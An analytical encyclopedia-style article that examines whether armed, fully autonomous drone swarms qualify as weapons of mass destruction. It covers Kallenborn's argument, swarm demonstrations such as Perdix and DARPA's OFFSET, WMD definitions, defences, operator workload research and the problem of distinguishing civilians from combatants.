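# Drone swarms as potential weapons of mass destruction, and proposals to control them

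## What a drone swarm is and what has been demonstrated

A drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles, in the air, on the ground or at sea, that share information and adjust their own behaviour to reach a common goal. The security analyst Zachary Kallenborn argued in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (2020) that an armed, fully autonomous swarm is a weapon of mass destruction (WMD), a disputed category that covers nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He reasoned that such a swarm could cause mass casualties and could not adequately distinguish civilian from military targets. Kallenborn, who works on uncrewed systems and WMD terrorism, was then a senior consultant at the firm ABS Group, and the US Air Force's Center for Strategic Deterrence Studies published his study.

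How much force the argument has depends partly on what counts as a swarm, and on what swarms have actually done so far.

### What counts as a swarm

Kallenborn defines a drone swarm as vehicles that share an objective, communicate with one another, and adjust their behavior in response without waiting for human instructions. The definition does not depend on the number of vehicles or the distance between them. He counts a US Navy test with four drone boats as a swarm, and the members of a swarm may be miles apart.

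He calls many drones used at once without communicating with each other "drones en masse." People coordinate all their actions, either live or through a program written in advance. His example is a January 2018 attack in which 13 improvised drones flew at two Russian bases in Syria. Anyone who can buy or build drones can use them en masse, but getting them to exchange information and act on it is a hard technical problem, particularly for groups without a state behind them. Drones en masse also reach the limits of human attention much sooner than swarms do, because people have to do all the coordinating.

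Light shows belong with drones en masse, although they look like swarms. The China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research body, published an account of a show in which the Chinese company EHang flew more than 1,000 drones. According to the account, the drones coordinated autonomously, but a drone lands if it cannot reach its programmed position, so each drone was following a script. Kallenborn does not apply the distinction strictly. He uses the thousand drones that drew the Olympic rings in 2018 as an example of complex swarm behaviour, and he lists Chinese thousand-drone flights among tests of swarms. If those flights were also scripted, his own definition excludes them, even though they account for the largest numbers of drones in his study.

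Swarming is also the name of a much older tactic, in which a force strikes one point from all directions. Mongol horse archers fought this way in the 12th and 13th centuries. Drone swarms are well suited to this tactic, but a group of drones can be a swarm without using it, for example when mapping a forest.

The WMD argument concerns only armed, fully autonomous drone swarms (AFADS). Besides carrying weapons, an AFADS must be self-mobile, meaning it moves without human direction, and self-targeting, meaning it picks what to attack without a human decision. Kallenborn explains why he requires both using the SGR-A1, an automated South Korean gun turret on the border with North Korea. The turret can select targets, but it cannot leave a strip of land where hardly any civilians go. A turret on wheels could follow a target into a village or drive there by mistake.

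An AFADS is therefore one form of lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), the term in UN talks for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action. The definition of a swarm does not require full autonomy, but Kallenborn expects it in very large swarms because no military could supply an operator for each armed drone in a swarm of tens or hundreds of thousands.

### How a swarm coordinates

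Engineers can centralise a swarm's decisions or distribute them among the drones, and working systems tend to do some of both. The best-documented examples come from OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme that the Pentagon's research agency DARPA began in 2017. Its final field experiment was in 2021. Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman each led a team that built a swarm of air and ground robots.

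*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes how the Raytheon BBN swarm carried out a typical job, inspecting a building. When the human commander requested the inspection, a central program called the dispatcher chose the nearest unassigned vehicles that had the right sensors. Each vehicle then planned its own route on board, and an aircraft blocked by another hovered and planned again.

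*From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes a Northrop Grumman swarm that used a mesh network, in which robots pass messages directly to their neighbours. In the Raytheon BBN swarm, by contrast, every message passed through a base station, and a vehicle behind a building or a stand of trees could lose its connection. The Northrop Grumman swarm still depended on a single program to turn the operator's orders into tasks, and without it nobody could command the swarm. The team planned to move that program onto the robots. A partner company had meanwhile tried out an auction system that let a robot take on a task even when it could reach other robots but not the operator.

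Members of a swarm can also divide the work. Kallenborn distinguishes drones that carry sensors, relay messages, carry weapons or act as decoys. In the building inspection, a modest real example, four aircraft photograph the sides and a fifth covers the roof from above.

When a swarm loses a member, the others can adjust, which engineers call self-healing. Aircraft in the Raytheon BBN swarm dropped out mostly because of low batteries. They could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes, and when one ran low, another could automatically take over its task.

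### Perdix and the Chinese records

In October 2016, three F/A-18 fighters released 103 Perdix micro-drones over China Lake, California. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had originally designed the drones. The Pentagon announced the test in January 2017 in a press release, *Department of Defense Announces Successful Micro-Drone Demonstration*. Kallenborn's study mistakenly gives that month as the date of the flight. In the release, William Roper, who directed the office behind the test, said the drones were not "pre-programmed synchronized individuals". Every Perdix communicated with every other, the swarm had no leader, and it could adapt when drones joined or dropped out.

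Roper said that people will always be in the loop in future networks, but he did not describe what the operators did that day. Kallenborn describes the drones as unarmed. The release is good evidence that 103 drones flew together, but weaker evidence of how much they decided among themselves, because it lists behaviours such as collective decision-making without giving data on them.

China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned company, set records with fixed-wing drones in the same period. It flew 67 at the Zhuhai air show in November 2016, beating a US Navy record of 50, according to Mönch's *Swarm Intelligence Key to Future Development*. A swarm of 103 Perdix drones had flown a month earlier, but the Pentagon had not yet announced it. CETC's next record, in June 2017, was 119 drones according to CGTN's *China launches world-record swarm of 119 drones* (2017), a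 Chinese state media report, or 117 according to Popular Science's *China is making 1,000-UAV drone swarms now*. CETC then flew 200. The defence publisher Janes (2020) dates that trial to November 2017, but Yicai Global reported the record on a 16 May, presumably in 2018, so CETC may have waited some months to publicise it.

How these drones coordinated is harder to establish than how many there were. Feng (2017), in *Drone swarms vs conventional arms*, described huge rubber bands launching the 119 aircraft one at a time, after which they flew in formations. CETC called this swarm intelligence, but drones can equally fly in formation by following a program written beforehand, and the number of drones doesn't show what the operators did. Popular Science, however, reported that the 2016 swarm's network generated improvised flight patterns. That swarm was unarmed, and the attack in its promotional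 video was computer animation.

### OFFSET's last experiment

OFFSET left a much better record, because the participants published their measurements and their failures. The program aimed to let a small infantry unit use as many as 250 robots in a city, though *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021) gives the number as "upwards of 250". OFFSET held its last field experiment in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an army base in Tennessee.

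Neither team ran 250 real robots at once. Northrop Grumman's team brought 274 and operated at most 174 together, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Raytheon BBN's team had planned to field at least 250 but ended up with 183. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* describes a run in which one user controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports more than 300 platforms in operations that combined both teams' machines.

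Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN both advertised control by a single person, which was true in a narrow sense. At Northrop Grumman's station, one operator gave the swarm all its orders, but a commander beside the operator decided what to do next, an engineer monitored the condition of the machines, and eight or nine people in the field handled logistics and safety. The orders were broad. In one mission, the operator set the whole swarm going with nine instructions, such as scanning an area the operator had sketched on a map. Raytheon BBN's commander worked in virtual reality. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) found that the commander's estimated workload often crossed the threshold for overload, but the missions succeeded.

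The robots were good at searching. In one run, 100 of Northrop Grumman's robots found about 600 objects in 20 minutes. The objects were printed codes that stood for people, bombs and other things of interest. The codes also labelled each "person" as hostile or friendly, so the experiment did not test whether a machine can recognise a fighter. The robots were unarmed, and small Bluetooth transmitters stood in for weapons.

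The swarm did less well at tasks other than searching. The ground robots could not determine their position precisely enough to get through doorways, and attempts to engage the mock enemy often failed for the same reason. Taranta and colleagues report that their team mostly stayed in the reconnaissance phase of a scenario whose later phases included a raid and the seizure of key terrain. The map lacked the town's trees, so the operator had to draw no-go zones around them by hand.

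OFFSET bears on Kallenborn's staffing argument. One person can evidently direct well over a hundred robots by giving orders to groups, so a swarm of that size does not force people to hand every decision to the machines. But most of the orders in OFFSET were for reconnaissance. OFFSET did not test whether an operator could approve a long series of strikes, each on its own evidence, which would be far more demanding when the operator's workload was already high.

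### Combat use and the plan for thousands

In 2020 Kallenborn could find no case of a true swarm in combat. In *Swarming Drones*, a later chapter in a handbook on drone warfare, he writes that Israel became the first state to use a drone swarm in combat in May 2021, against Hamas in Gaza. This shows that swarms had moved beyond test ranges. Whether this one was an AFADS depends on whether the drones chose their own targets or a person approved each strike, which the term "swarm" does not specify.

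DARPA has also planned a project far larger than OFFSET, called Autonomous Multi-Domain Adaptive Swarms-of-Swarms (AMASS). Thousands of autonomous drones on land, at sea and in the air, some of them lethal, would work together against an enemy's area defences. These details come from contract documents that the news site The Debrief found and that The Post Millennial's *Pentagon developing drone swarm 'weapon of mass destruction'* summarises. The contract was reported to be worth $78 million, and the project was then still in planning. Pentagon policy requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Kallenborn doubted that this would be possible at such a scale. He granted that AMASS might in theory only jam enemy equipment, though he thought that unlikely.

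### Swarm sizes in 2026

Reported swarms have hardly grown since 2017, when CETC reached 200 drones. In January 2026 Chinese state television showed a single operator directing 200 fixed-wing drones in a test by the National University of Defence Technology. DroneXL (2026) called this a milestone that American systems had not publicly matched. The single operator and the simultaneous launch from several vehicles seem to be new.

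Western figures are lower. In August 2026 The Times reported that at least six European companies had tested systems with which one person controls 18 drones, that American contractors had shown autonomous networks of more than 100, and that the Pentagon was working on a "swarm of swarms" of up to 500. These numbers come second-hand from Karpenko (2026), *Рои автономных дронов с ИИ способны в ближайшее время стать массовым оружием*, an article on the Russian state news site Vesti. If they are right, the American networks are not clearly an advance on OFFSET, and the 500-drone swarm is still only planned. More recently, the Pentagon has focused on software. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that on 19 November the Pentagon announced progress on a program that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet of uncrewed vehicles.

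The smaller tests of 2026 are more informative about autonomy. In Wales, British companies flew eight quadcopters that took off by themselves. Two scouted ahead while the others tracked targets, and a human gave the go-ahead to strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine helps UK build hunter-killer drone swarm* (2026), which draws on The Telegraph. On Salisbury Plain, in England, Australian, British and American soldiers tested swarms that divided a search sector among themselves and picked out targets in woodland (Australian Department of Defence, 2026). A Swedish drone showed more autonomy by bombing a target it had picked itself, although it relied on a map that a human had drawn. That test, described in Amir's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026), used a single drone rather than a swarm.

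Sources disagree about whether drone swarms are already in use in the war in Ukraine. *NATO Drones* (Fink and Westlake, 2026) says that Ukraine uses drone swarm systems. Three weeks earlier, in an interview for *Race to build drone swarms could decide Ukraine, says Petraeus* (Hauschild, 2026), former CIA director David Petraeus spoke of swarms as something neither side yet had. Both may be right if the systems in use are small, since Petraeus had in mind dozens of drones attacking as one. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, argues that a preoccupation with fully autonomous swarms overlooks intermediate capabilities that are closer to hand, such as a salvo under one operator in which the drones can respond to some threats automatically.

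None of these demonstrations, as reported, meets the AFADS definition. Perdix was unarmed, OFFSET's weapons were simulated, CETC's drones flew in formation, and in Wales a person kept the decision to strike. Israel's operation and the Ukrainian systems are the uncertain cases, because they involve real combat and humans' role in choosing targets is not established. Each element of an AFADS now exists separately: swarms that steer themselves, swarms in combat, and a single drone that selects and hits its own target. Nobody has shown them combined, least of all at the scale where Kallenborn says human operators could not keep up. That scale, tens of thousands of drones, is roughly a hundred times the largest swarm reported in 2026.

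## Whether a swarm can do harm on the scale of a weapon of mass destruction

Nobody has yet seen an AFADS attack, so the claim that one could kill on a mass scale can't be based on past attacks. The claim also depends on the definition of "mass destruction", which governments have never agreed on.

### What counts as a weapon of mass destruction

The best-known definition, from the United Nations, covers atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and any future weapons "comparable in destructive effect". The UN's Commission for Conventional Armaments adopted it in 1948, according to a later resolution of the UN General Assembly and to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, in *New weapons of mass destruction* (1979). Kallenborn mistakenly dates it to 1946 and credits the General Assembly, possibly because the Assembly called that year for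 the elimination of weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". The Assembly reaffirmed the 1948 definition in 1977.

A swarm with ordinary explosives could count as a weapon of mass destruction only under the Commission's clause on future weapons. Time reported that an American adviser, Franklin Lindsay, proposed a looser test, which would have included any invention that could do as much damage as a natural disaster such as an earthquake or a famine. The United States said in 2008 that no new weapon of mass destruction had appeared since 1948. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, the US delegation repeated this view when it cast the only vote against a General Assembly resolution on preventing such weapons.

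Within the US government the term has many meanings. Seth Carus, whose study Kallenborn relies on, counted 20 definitions in official use and sorted them into six groups:

1. nuclear, biological and chemical weapons;
2. those three plus radiological weapons (together, CBRN weapons);
3. CBRN weapons plus high explosives;
4. CBRN weapons, if they cause massive destruction or kill large numbers of people;
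5. any weapon that does so, whether or not it is a CBRN weapon;
6. weapons of mass destruction "or effect", which can include cyberattacks.

Kallenborn finds fault with all of these definitions. A list of weapon types gives no reason for grouping them, so it cannot be used to decide whether a new type belongs. A definition based on effects includes things that are not weapons, such as the airliners that hijackers flew into buildings on 11 September 2001. He also rejects the UN wording, because it compares new weapons with chemical and biological ones, some of which do very little damage. By that standard a handgun would qualify, since an assassin used ricin to kill just one man, the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov.

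His objection to the UN wording is weak. Later in the same study he dismisses the point that some swarms are tiny, because almost any traditional WMD can be reduced to a trivial size. By the same reasoning, the UN definition can sensibly refer to what chemical weapons do when an army uses them in quantity, which is a vague but usable standard.

American criminal law defines weapons of mass destruction far more broadly. *Title 18* of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to use one without lawful authority, and counts any "destructive device" as one, a term the Code defines elsewhere to include any explosive bomb, grenade or mine. A person who attacked someone with a single grenade on a single drone could therefore face a WMD charge. Because this definition doesn't require mass casualties, it doesn't support the argument that swarms can cause them.

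Some critics would drop the term "WMD" because it groups nuclear weapons with much less destructive ones, which makes those sound worse. Kallenborn (2020), in *In Defense of 'WMD'*, replies that "CBRN" mixes unlike weapons just as badly and offers no rule for adding new ones. He also doubts that the label itself frightens people. In a 2012 Washington Post poll, 17% of respondents favoured American military involvement in Syria, but 63% did if Syria used chemical weapons against its people, and that question named chemical weapons specifically.

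### Kallenborn's three tests

Since no definition of a weapon of mass destruction satisfies him, Kallenborn asks why governments treat such weapons differently from others. He finds three reasons: the degree of harm, morality and the method of action.

He gauges the harm chemical weapons can do by the First World War, in which they caused more than 1.3 million casualties and about 90,000 deaths. He thinks drone swarms could in theory reach any threshold for mass casualties, though he rates them as less lethal than traditional WMD. He objects to WMD on moral grounds because nobody can use them without killing civilians. By this standard only an AFADS counts as a WMD, because in his view it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. A swarm whose operators choose its targets is no worse in this respect than any other long-range munition.

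Swarms fail the last test, as he concedes. Disease, poison and radiation injure people in ways that bullets and blast do not, can keep doing harm long after an attack, and require special protective equipment such as respirators. Drones carry ordinary weapons, whether or not the drones are autonomous.

An AFADS therefore passes two of the three tests, but Kallenborn does not say how many a weapon must pass to count as a WMD. The existing category does not settle this, because it does not fit his tests either. The UN list includes radiological weapons, which he excludes from those that easily cause mass casualties. The failed test still matters in practice, because much of the work of WMD agencies is detecting unusual agents and protecting people from them, and Kallenborn writes that it would make no sense for an organisation with that focus to take on AFADS.

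His 2020 study states that drone swarms "as a class" are not WMD, but the abstract of his later handbook chapter on swarming drones calls them WMD without qualification. The study's argument cannot support the broader claim, because a swarm under human control fails both the morality and the method-of-action criteria for a WMD.

The dispute is about swarms armed with conventional weapons. A swarm carrying chemical, biological or radiological agents would be a WMD because of its cargo, as a crop duster or an artillery shell with the same cargo would be.

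### A thousand grenades

In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US Military Academy at West Point, Kallenborn argues that the exact threshold for mass destruction hardly matters, because a state can add drones to a swarm until it passes the threshold, whether that is 1,000 casualties or 2,000. Kallenborn's *In Defense of 'WMD'* gives a rough baseline for a swarm capable of mass destruction: 1,000 drones, each carrying as much explosive as one M67, the standard American fragmentation grenade. He calls this a heuristic and says proper modelling should replace it.

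The baseline swarm carries little explosive in total. An M67 grenade holds 6.5 ounces, or about 184 grams, according to FAS's *M67 Fragmentation Hand Grenade*, so a thousand hold about 184 kilograms. That is less than half the roughly 430 kilograms in one large aircraft bomb, the American 2,000-pound Mark 84. The smallest nuclear yield that Kallenborn mentions, equivalent to 20 tons of TNT, is about a hundred times the swarm's total.

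The claim therefore has to rest on aim rather than explosive mass. A large bomb releases most of its energy in one place, much of it into the ground and buildings, whereas a thousand small charges could each be sent to a different place where somebody is. The number of casualties is the number of drones, times the share that get through, times the average number of people each one hurts. For the baseline swarm to cause 1,000 casualties, every drone has to arrive and hurt one person, or half of them have to arrive and hurt two each. Kallenborn doesn't estimate the share that would arrive or the harm each would do, and in the Modern War Institute article he grants that the harm depends heavily on context, including the defences.

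Kallenborn is more confident about the number of drones, citing Intel's flights of 100 at once in 2016, 300 in 2017 and 2,018 in 2018. But Intel built these drones for light shows, and Kallenborn concedes in a note to his study that those at the 2018 Olympics were not a true swarm. Intel's flights show that one company can keep two thousand drones in the air without collisions, but not that each drone can find a different target, as it would have to for his argument to hold. Kallenborn himself says coordination is the main limit on a swarm's size, and the largest fixed-wing swarm reported in 2026 had 200 drones.

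However, coordination may matter less than Kallenborn supposes. Autonomous drones could in principle attack separately, without exchanging information, and still kill a great many people. He mentions this possibility in another note, although he expects that large numbers of drones would have to communicate to avoid accidents. He also accepts that any LAWS capable of mass casualties could count as a WMD. The premise about harm therefore requires large numbers of autonomous weapons but does not require them to swarm, although swarming would make them more effective.

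### Whether other arsenals scale in the same way

An army can also add more shells, rifles or bombs. In one night in March 1945, American bombers killed perhaps 100,000 people in Tokyo, mostly with incendiaries. That is comparable to the death toll at Hiroshima, yet incendiary bombs are still considered conventional weapons. If every weapon that could pass a threshold of harm when used in large enough numbers counted as a WMD, most of the world's arsenals would be WMD.

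Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues that autonomous drones can be weapons of mass destruction because they do not need people to aim them. Russell had worked on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty for more than a decade before Human Rights Watch recruited him to its campaign against autonomous weapons in 2013 (Russell 2022). He argues that a million rifles need a million soldiers to fire them, but a handful of people could program and launch a million autonomous drones. In an interview that Kallenborn quotes, Russell said such weapons become WMD automatically "because you can launch as many as you want".

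This argument works well when swarms are compared with rifles, but less well when they are compared with bombs and missiles, since a small bomber crew can already kill thousands. Compared with those weapons, autonomy would add the ability to select targets, so a few people could attack a whole city while aiming at individuals. They would still need others to build, store, maintain and launch the drones, and even OFFSET's single operators needed a crew in the field.

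### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

Russell made his case to the public with *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, released in November 2017. In the film, swarms of tiny drones use facial recognition to find and kill people, including activists and politicians, and a fictional manufacturer boasts that $25 million worth of the drones could wipe out half a city. Russell showed the film at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons. According to Kallenborn, it had more than 70 million views by the end of 2018. Kallenborn opens his study by asking whether Russell is right.

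Paul Scharre thought the film badly misleading. Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), had led the working group behind the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. In an article for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, excerpted by CNAS (2017), he called the film "very much science fiction". He accepted that the technology existed but disputed four assumptions, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as WMD, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large coordinated attacks. He said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

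Russell and several co-authors replied point by point in the same magazine. Scharre answered that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what a technology will lead to, and that the disagreement is as much about politics and institutions as about engineering (extract in CNAS 2018).

Three of Scharre's four assumptions concern who would build or obtain the weapons, so they bear on how likely an attack is but do not challenge Kallenborn's claim about capacity. Events soon made the last of these look less far-fetched. Scharre (2018) observed in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* that several non-state groups had launched saturation drone attacks in the previous few weeks. However, the best-known attack of that period, on Russian bases in Syria, was not a massacre. Russia said that it stopped every drone and that nobody was hurt.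 The group that claimed responsibility said it had destroyed a missile launcher worth about $400 million, but Kallenborn could find no independent confirmation.

The remaining assumption, about defences, does affect how much harm a swarm could do. Russell expects people to invent defences, and in Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?* he suggested electromagnetic weapons or clouds of counter-drones. Asked whether anything would work against swarms of millions, he laughed and said, "I feel like we don't want to find out."

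### Defences and the war in Ukraine

Defenders have many more options against drones than against nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Kallenborn lists machine guns, lasers, high-powered microwaves, jamming, nets and other swarms, and cites a count of 537 counter-drone systems on the market. He cautions that some were still in development, and that small drones could increasingly fly without a radio link, which makes jamming harder. The published analyses he found had mixed results. In one model, eight drones attacking an American destroyer would probably score four hits, but existing jamming equipment would cut that number significantly.

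The war in Ukraine has since tested drones and defences on a much larger scale. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, writes that drone strikes account for 80% of the war's casualties, even though 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. If both figures are right, drones can be effective even when defences stop most of them, because they are cheap enough to lose. At that rate, 250 of Kallenborn's thousand drones would arrive, and each would have to cause four casualties on average to reach a total of 1,000.

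These figures are hard to apply to an AFADS, because human pilots fly most of the small attack drones in Ukraine and the casualties have built up over years of separate strikes. The war does show that small, individually aimed charges can kill on a very large scale, which supports the idea behind the thousand-grenade baseline. It also shows that they can do so without full autonomy if an army trains enough pilots. No single drone attack has had an effect like that of a chemical or nuclear weapon.

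The loss rate is even less certain to carry over. Soldiers at the front have jammers, nets and some warning, while civilians in most cities have none of these, so more drones might get through. Choussat also considers jamming the most important defence of the war so far, but expects it to lose much of its value once drones make their own decisions and need no control signal. He thinks physical defences can protect particular sites but not a whole city. His forecast is plausible, but nobody has fielded such drones in quantity, so it is hard to predict how well they would work or how well defenders would adapt.

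### Four uses of a weapon of mass destruction

Kallenborn also assesses how well swarms would serve four purposes for which states and terrorists have wanted WMD: causing mass casualties, deterring an enemy, assassinating people and keeping an enemy out of an area. He rates swarms on their capacity for harm, the defences against them, their stealth and how long they can stay in action.

He thinks swarms would be highly effective at causing mass casualties, especially among people without air defences, such as infantry and crowds of civilians, and he worries that a state might use them for genocide. He rates them poorly for assassination, since a large swarm is noisy and conspicuous and a single drone would usually do better. Their value for keeping an enemy out of an area varies, because batteries run down and bad weather can ground small aircraft. He considers them a weak strategic deterrent,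 because a deterrent has to be reliable and an enemy who believes it can stop the swarm will not be deterred.

Choussat reaches the opposite conclusion about deterrence. He thinks the great powers would gain little from drone swarms, but a weaker state could use them to threaten a superpower without having nuclear arms. He argues that chemical weapons are hard to spread over a whole city, so they cause extreme fear but limited destruction and invite massive retaliation. Biological weapons act slowly and may spread back to the country that used them. Drones, he argues, could besiege an entire city without the effects spreading beyond it.

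Kallenborn and Choussat disagree partly because Kallenborn compares swarms mainly with nuclear weapons, while Choussat compares them with the alternatives for a state that has none. Some of Kallenborn's own observations support Choussat's case. He notes that conventionally armed swarms would act faster than biological weapons and depend less on the weather than chemical ones. They still disagree about how far anyone could rely on a swarm to get through. Choussat's point about retaliation can also count against his case. An attack that trapped a city's population for weeks would surely provoke a response at least as severe as a chemical attack would, and he does not explain why a state that feared retaliation for a chemical attack would risk it for a swarm attack.

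A commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, objected that someone who wants to kill civilians at random has easier ways to do it, such as driving a truck into a crowd. This objection is persuasive when applied to terrorists. In Nice in 2016, one man with a truck killed 86 people, and Kallenborn himself expects that only advanced militaries will be able to build sophisticated swarms in the near term. The objection is weaker when applied to states. Each truck needs a driver who is willing to kill and probably to die, so truck attacks do not scale up in the way Russell fears autonomous weapons would.

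## Whether an autonomous swarm can tell soldiers from civilians

Kallenborn's other premise is that an AFADS cannot adequately tell civilians from soldiers. He argues that a large swarm would overload its human operators, which will push armies that want large swarms to let the drones choose their own targets. Because software cannot yet reliably separate civilians from combatants, a large armed swarm would kill indiscriminately, as nuclear, chemical and biological weapons do.

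### What the law means by "indiscriminate"

Distinction is the rule of the law of war that attackers must aim at combatants and military objects, not at civilians. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, bans three kinds of indiscriminate attack:

- (a) an attack that nobody directs at a specific military objective;
- (b) an attack with a weapon or method that nobody can direct at one;
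- (c) an attack with a weapon or method whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires.

Kallenborn needs to show that an AFADS is indiscriminate by nature, because people can misuse almost any weapon. A soldier who fires a rifle blindly into a market, for example, is using an accurate weapon indiscriminately. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if even a careful user could not use it discriminately in the conditions it is meant for.

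Kallenborn's comparison of drone swarms with existing WMD is imperfect. Wind can carry gas into a town, and a nuclear blast is too large to spare the people around its target. By his figures, the Hiroshima bomb killed about 20,000 soldiers and at least 70,000 civilians. The harm from a small explosive drone stays close to where it strikes, but its software may choose the wrong target. Whether anyone can direct a swarm at a military objective therefore depends on how good its software is.

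### How many drones one person can supervise

Kallenborn expects operators to be overloaded even if they decide only when to fire, because they would have to follow images from many distant sensors. More operators could share the work, but adding them would cancel the savings. He also cites a 2017 study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in which about a third of the Air Force drone operators in a focus group showed signs of burnout. Those operators were not running swarms, so their burnout is weak evidence about swarm size.

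Julie Adams and her colleagues measured the workload of the two people who commanded Raytheon BBN's swarm at OFFSET's last field experiment. Over twelve shifts, the commanders wore a chest strap that recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, and usually a microphone as well. An algorithm turned the readings into a workload score every five seconds, and a score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Rain kept four of the shifts indoors, with only simulated vehicles. On the main outdoor days, the commanders had between 81 and 93 real vehicles, plus simulated ones on some shifts.

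About 3% of the usable scores (377 of 12,181) showed overload. The longest spell lasted four minutes and fifteen seconds, while the communications network was failing. Overload was most frequent during a demonstration for visitors, when 16% of the scores in the first 35 minutes showed it.

Adams and colleagues did not measure the commanders' visual workload, which is the data the WMD argument most needs. The commanders' virtual-reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used averages from a model instead. One commander considered vision the largest part of the job, and a person approving strikes from camera images would rely on it at least as much. Both commanders had also helped develop the system, so ordinary soldiers might find it harder to use.

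In *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, an Oregon State University podcast interview, Adams compared the commander to a quarterback choosing from prepared plays. Launching a ready-made mission plan hardly changed the workload, but preparing new orders raised it. One commander felt "red lined" when the job required constant, detailed orders. On one occasion, the commander had to pick out simulated drones among real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the crew nearby. Approving strikes one by one would probably strain an operator similarly.

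*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of how well people keep track of individual drones. The 34 participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones and then had to name the colour of the one that had vanished. Accuracy fell when the number of drones jumped by eight or more from one clip to the next, while smaller changes made little difference. Hunt and colleagues also note that the size of swarm a person can manage has no universal limit, because it depends on the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour.

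*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating high-stakes engineering and operations, concludes from Adams's results that designers should move people from piloting to setting goals, handling exceptions and authorising actions. The operator would no longer have to fly the drones, but a person would still decide whether to attack. The harder limit is probably the number of separate targets. One person can send fifty drones at a warship with a single decision, but would have to make fifty decisions to attack fifty different people.

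### Why armies might refuse full autonomy

Kallenborn describes other reasons to make swarms autonomous besides operator overload. A swarm that chooses its own targets can fire sooner, and it keeps working if the enemy kills the operator or jams the radio link. Better controls would not remove those advantages.

Kallenborn also gives several reasons why states might refuse. A coding error could turn the swarm on their own troops or civilians. A swarm that strayed across a border could draw another country into the war. Hackers could introduce faults that are hard to find in complex software. The public at home and abroad might object. Military culture could also discourage them. The US Air Force prefers to call its drones "remotely piloted", which he links to the standing of pilots in that service. He concludes only that AFADS are plausible.

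The Pentagon is running a competition called Swarm Forge to develop autonomous swarms. In its trials, the drones can find and attack a target autonomously, but a human commander confirms the choice, according to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg article. Lorenz Meier, who runs the drone software company Auterion, said a commander always checks the target for now, but the technology can already work without that check. He wants to be able to offer this if customers ask, and regards its use as a political decision.

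Kallenborn's classification of AFADS as weapons of mass destruction depends on whether their software can tell soldiers from civilians well enough. An AFADS chooses its own targets by definition, so there would be none if every army kept a person in charge of targeting, but that would not refute the classification.

### A rake or a rifle

Kallenborn's basic example is a machine that has to tell whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake, perhaps through rain or in shadow. Identifying the object correctly doesn't establish whether the person is a civilian, because a farmer may own a rifle and a guerrilla may wear a farmer's clothes. Recognising a uniform isn't enough either, because the law protects soldiers too badly wounded or ill to fight, although Kallenborn adds in his Modern War Institute article that an injured soldier who is pointing a weapon may still be a lawful target. The machine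 therefore has to recognise objects and also judge what people are doing and whether they can still fight.

The roboticist Noel Sharkey doubted in 2012 that machines would soon be able to tell soldiers from civilians. Kallenborn quotes him as saying that the next 50 years might bring "some limited sensory and visual discrimination in certain narrowly constrained circumstances". The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could eventually do better than soldiers. He argues that a robot is expendable, so it can hold its fire when a frightened soldier would shoot. It also has no emotions to cloud its judgement and is less prone to see what it expects to see. It may have better sensors, combine more information faster, and report violations by the humans it works with.

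Kallenborn accepts part of Arkin's argument, but answers that armies will not want to lose valuable robots, and that freedom from emotion and bias helps only a machine whose judgement is already close to a human's. He largely leaves unanswered Arkin's points about sensors and information, which seem the most promising because several drones could look at the same person from different sides. According to Kallenborn, both camps agreed in 2020 that machines would not be able to tell soldiers from civilians on the battlefield in the near term, so their dispute was about the longer term.

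Target recognition has since reached the battlefield. Meier says that drones with Auterion's technology have carried out hundreds of strikes in Ukraine using AI to help identify targets, though the Ukrainian military would not comment. These figures show that armies find the technology useful, but they don't measure how often it mistakes a civilian for a soldier. According to the British Army's *Strength in swarms*, AI needs thousands of images before it can reliably tell friendly from enemy forces.

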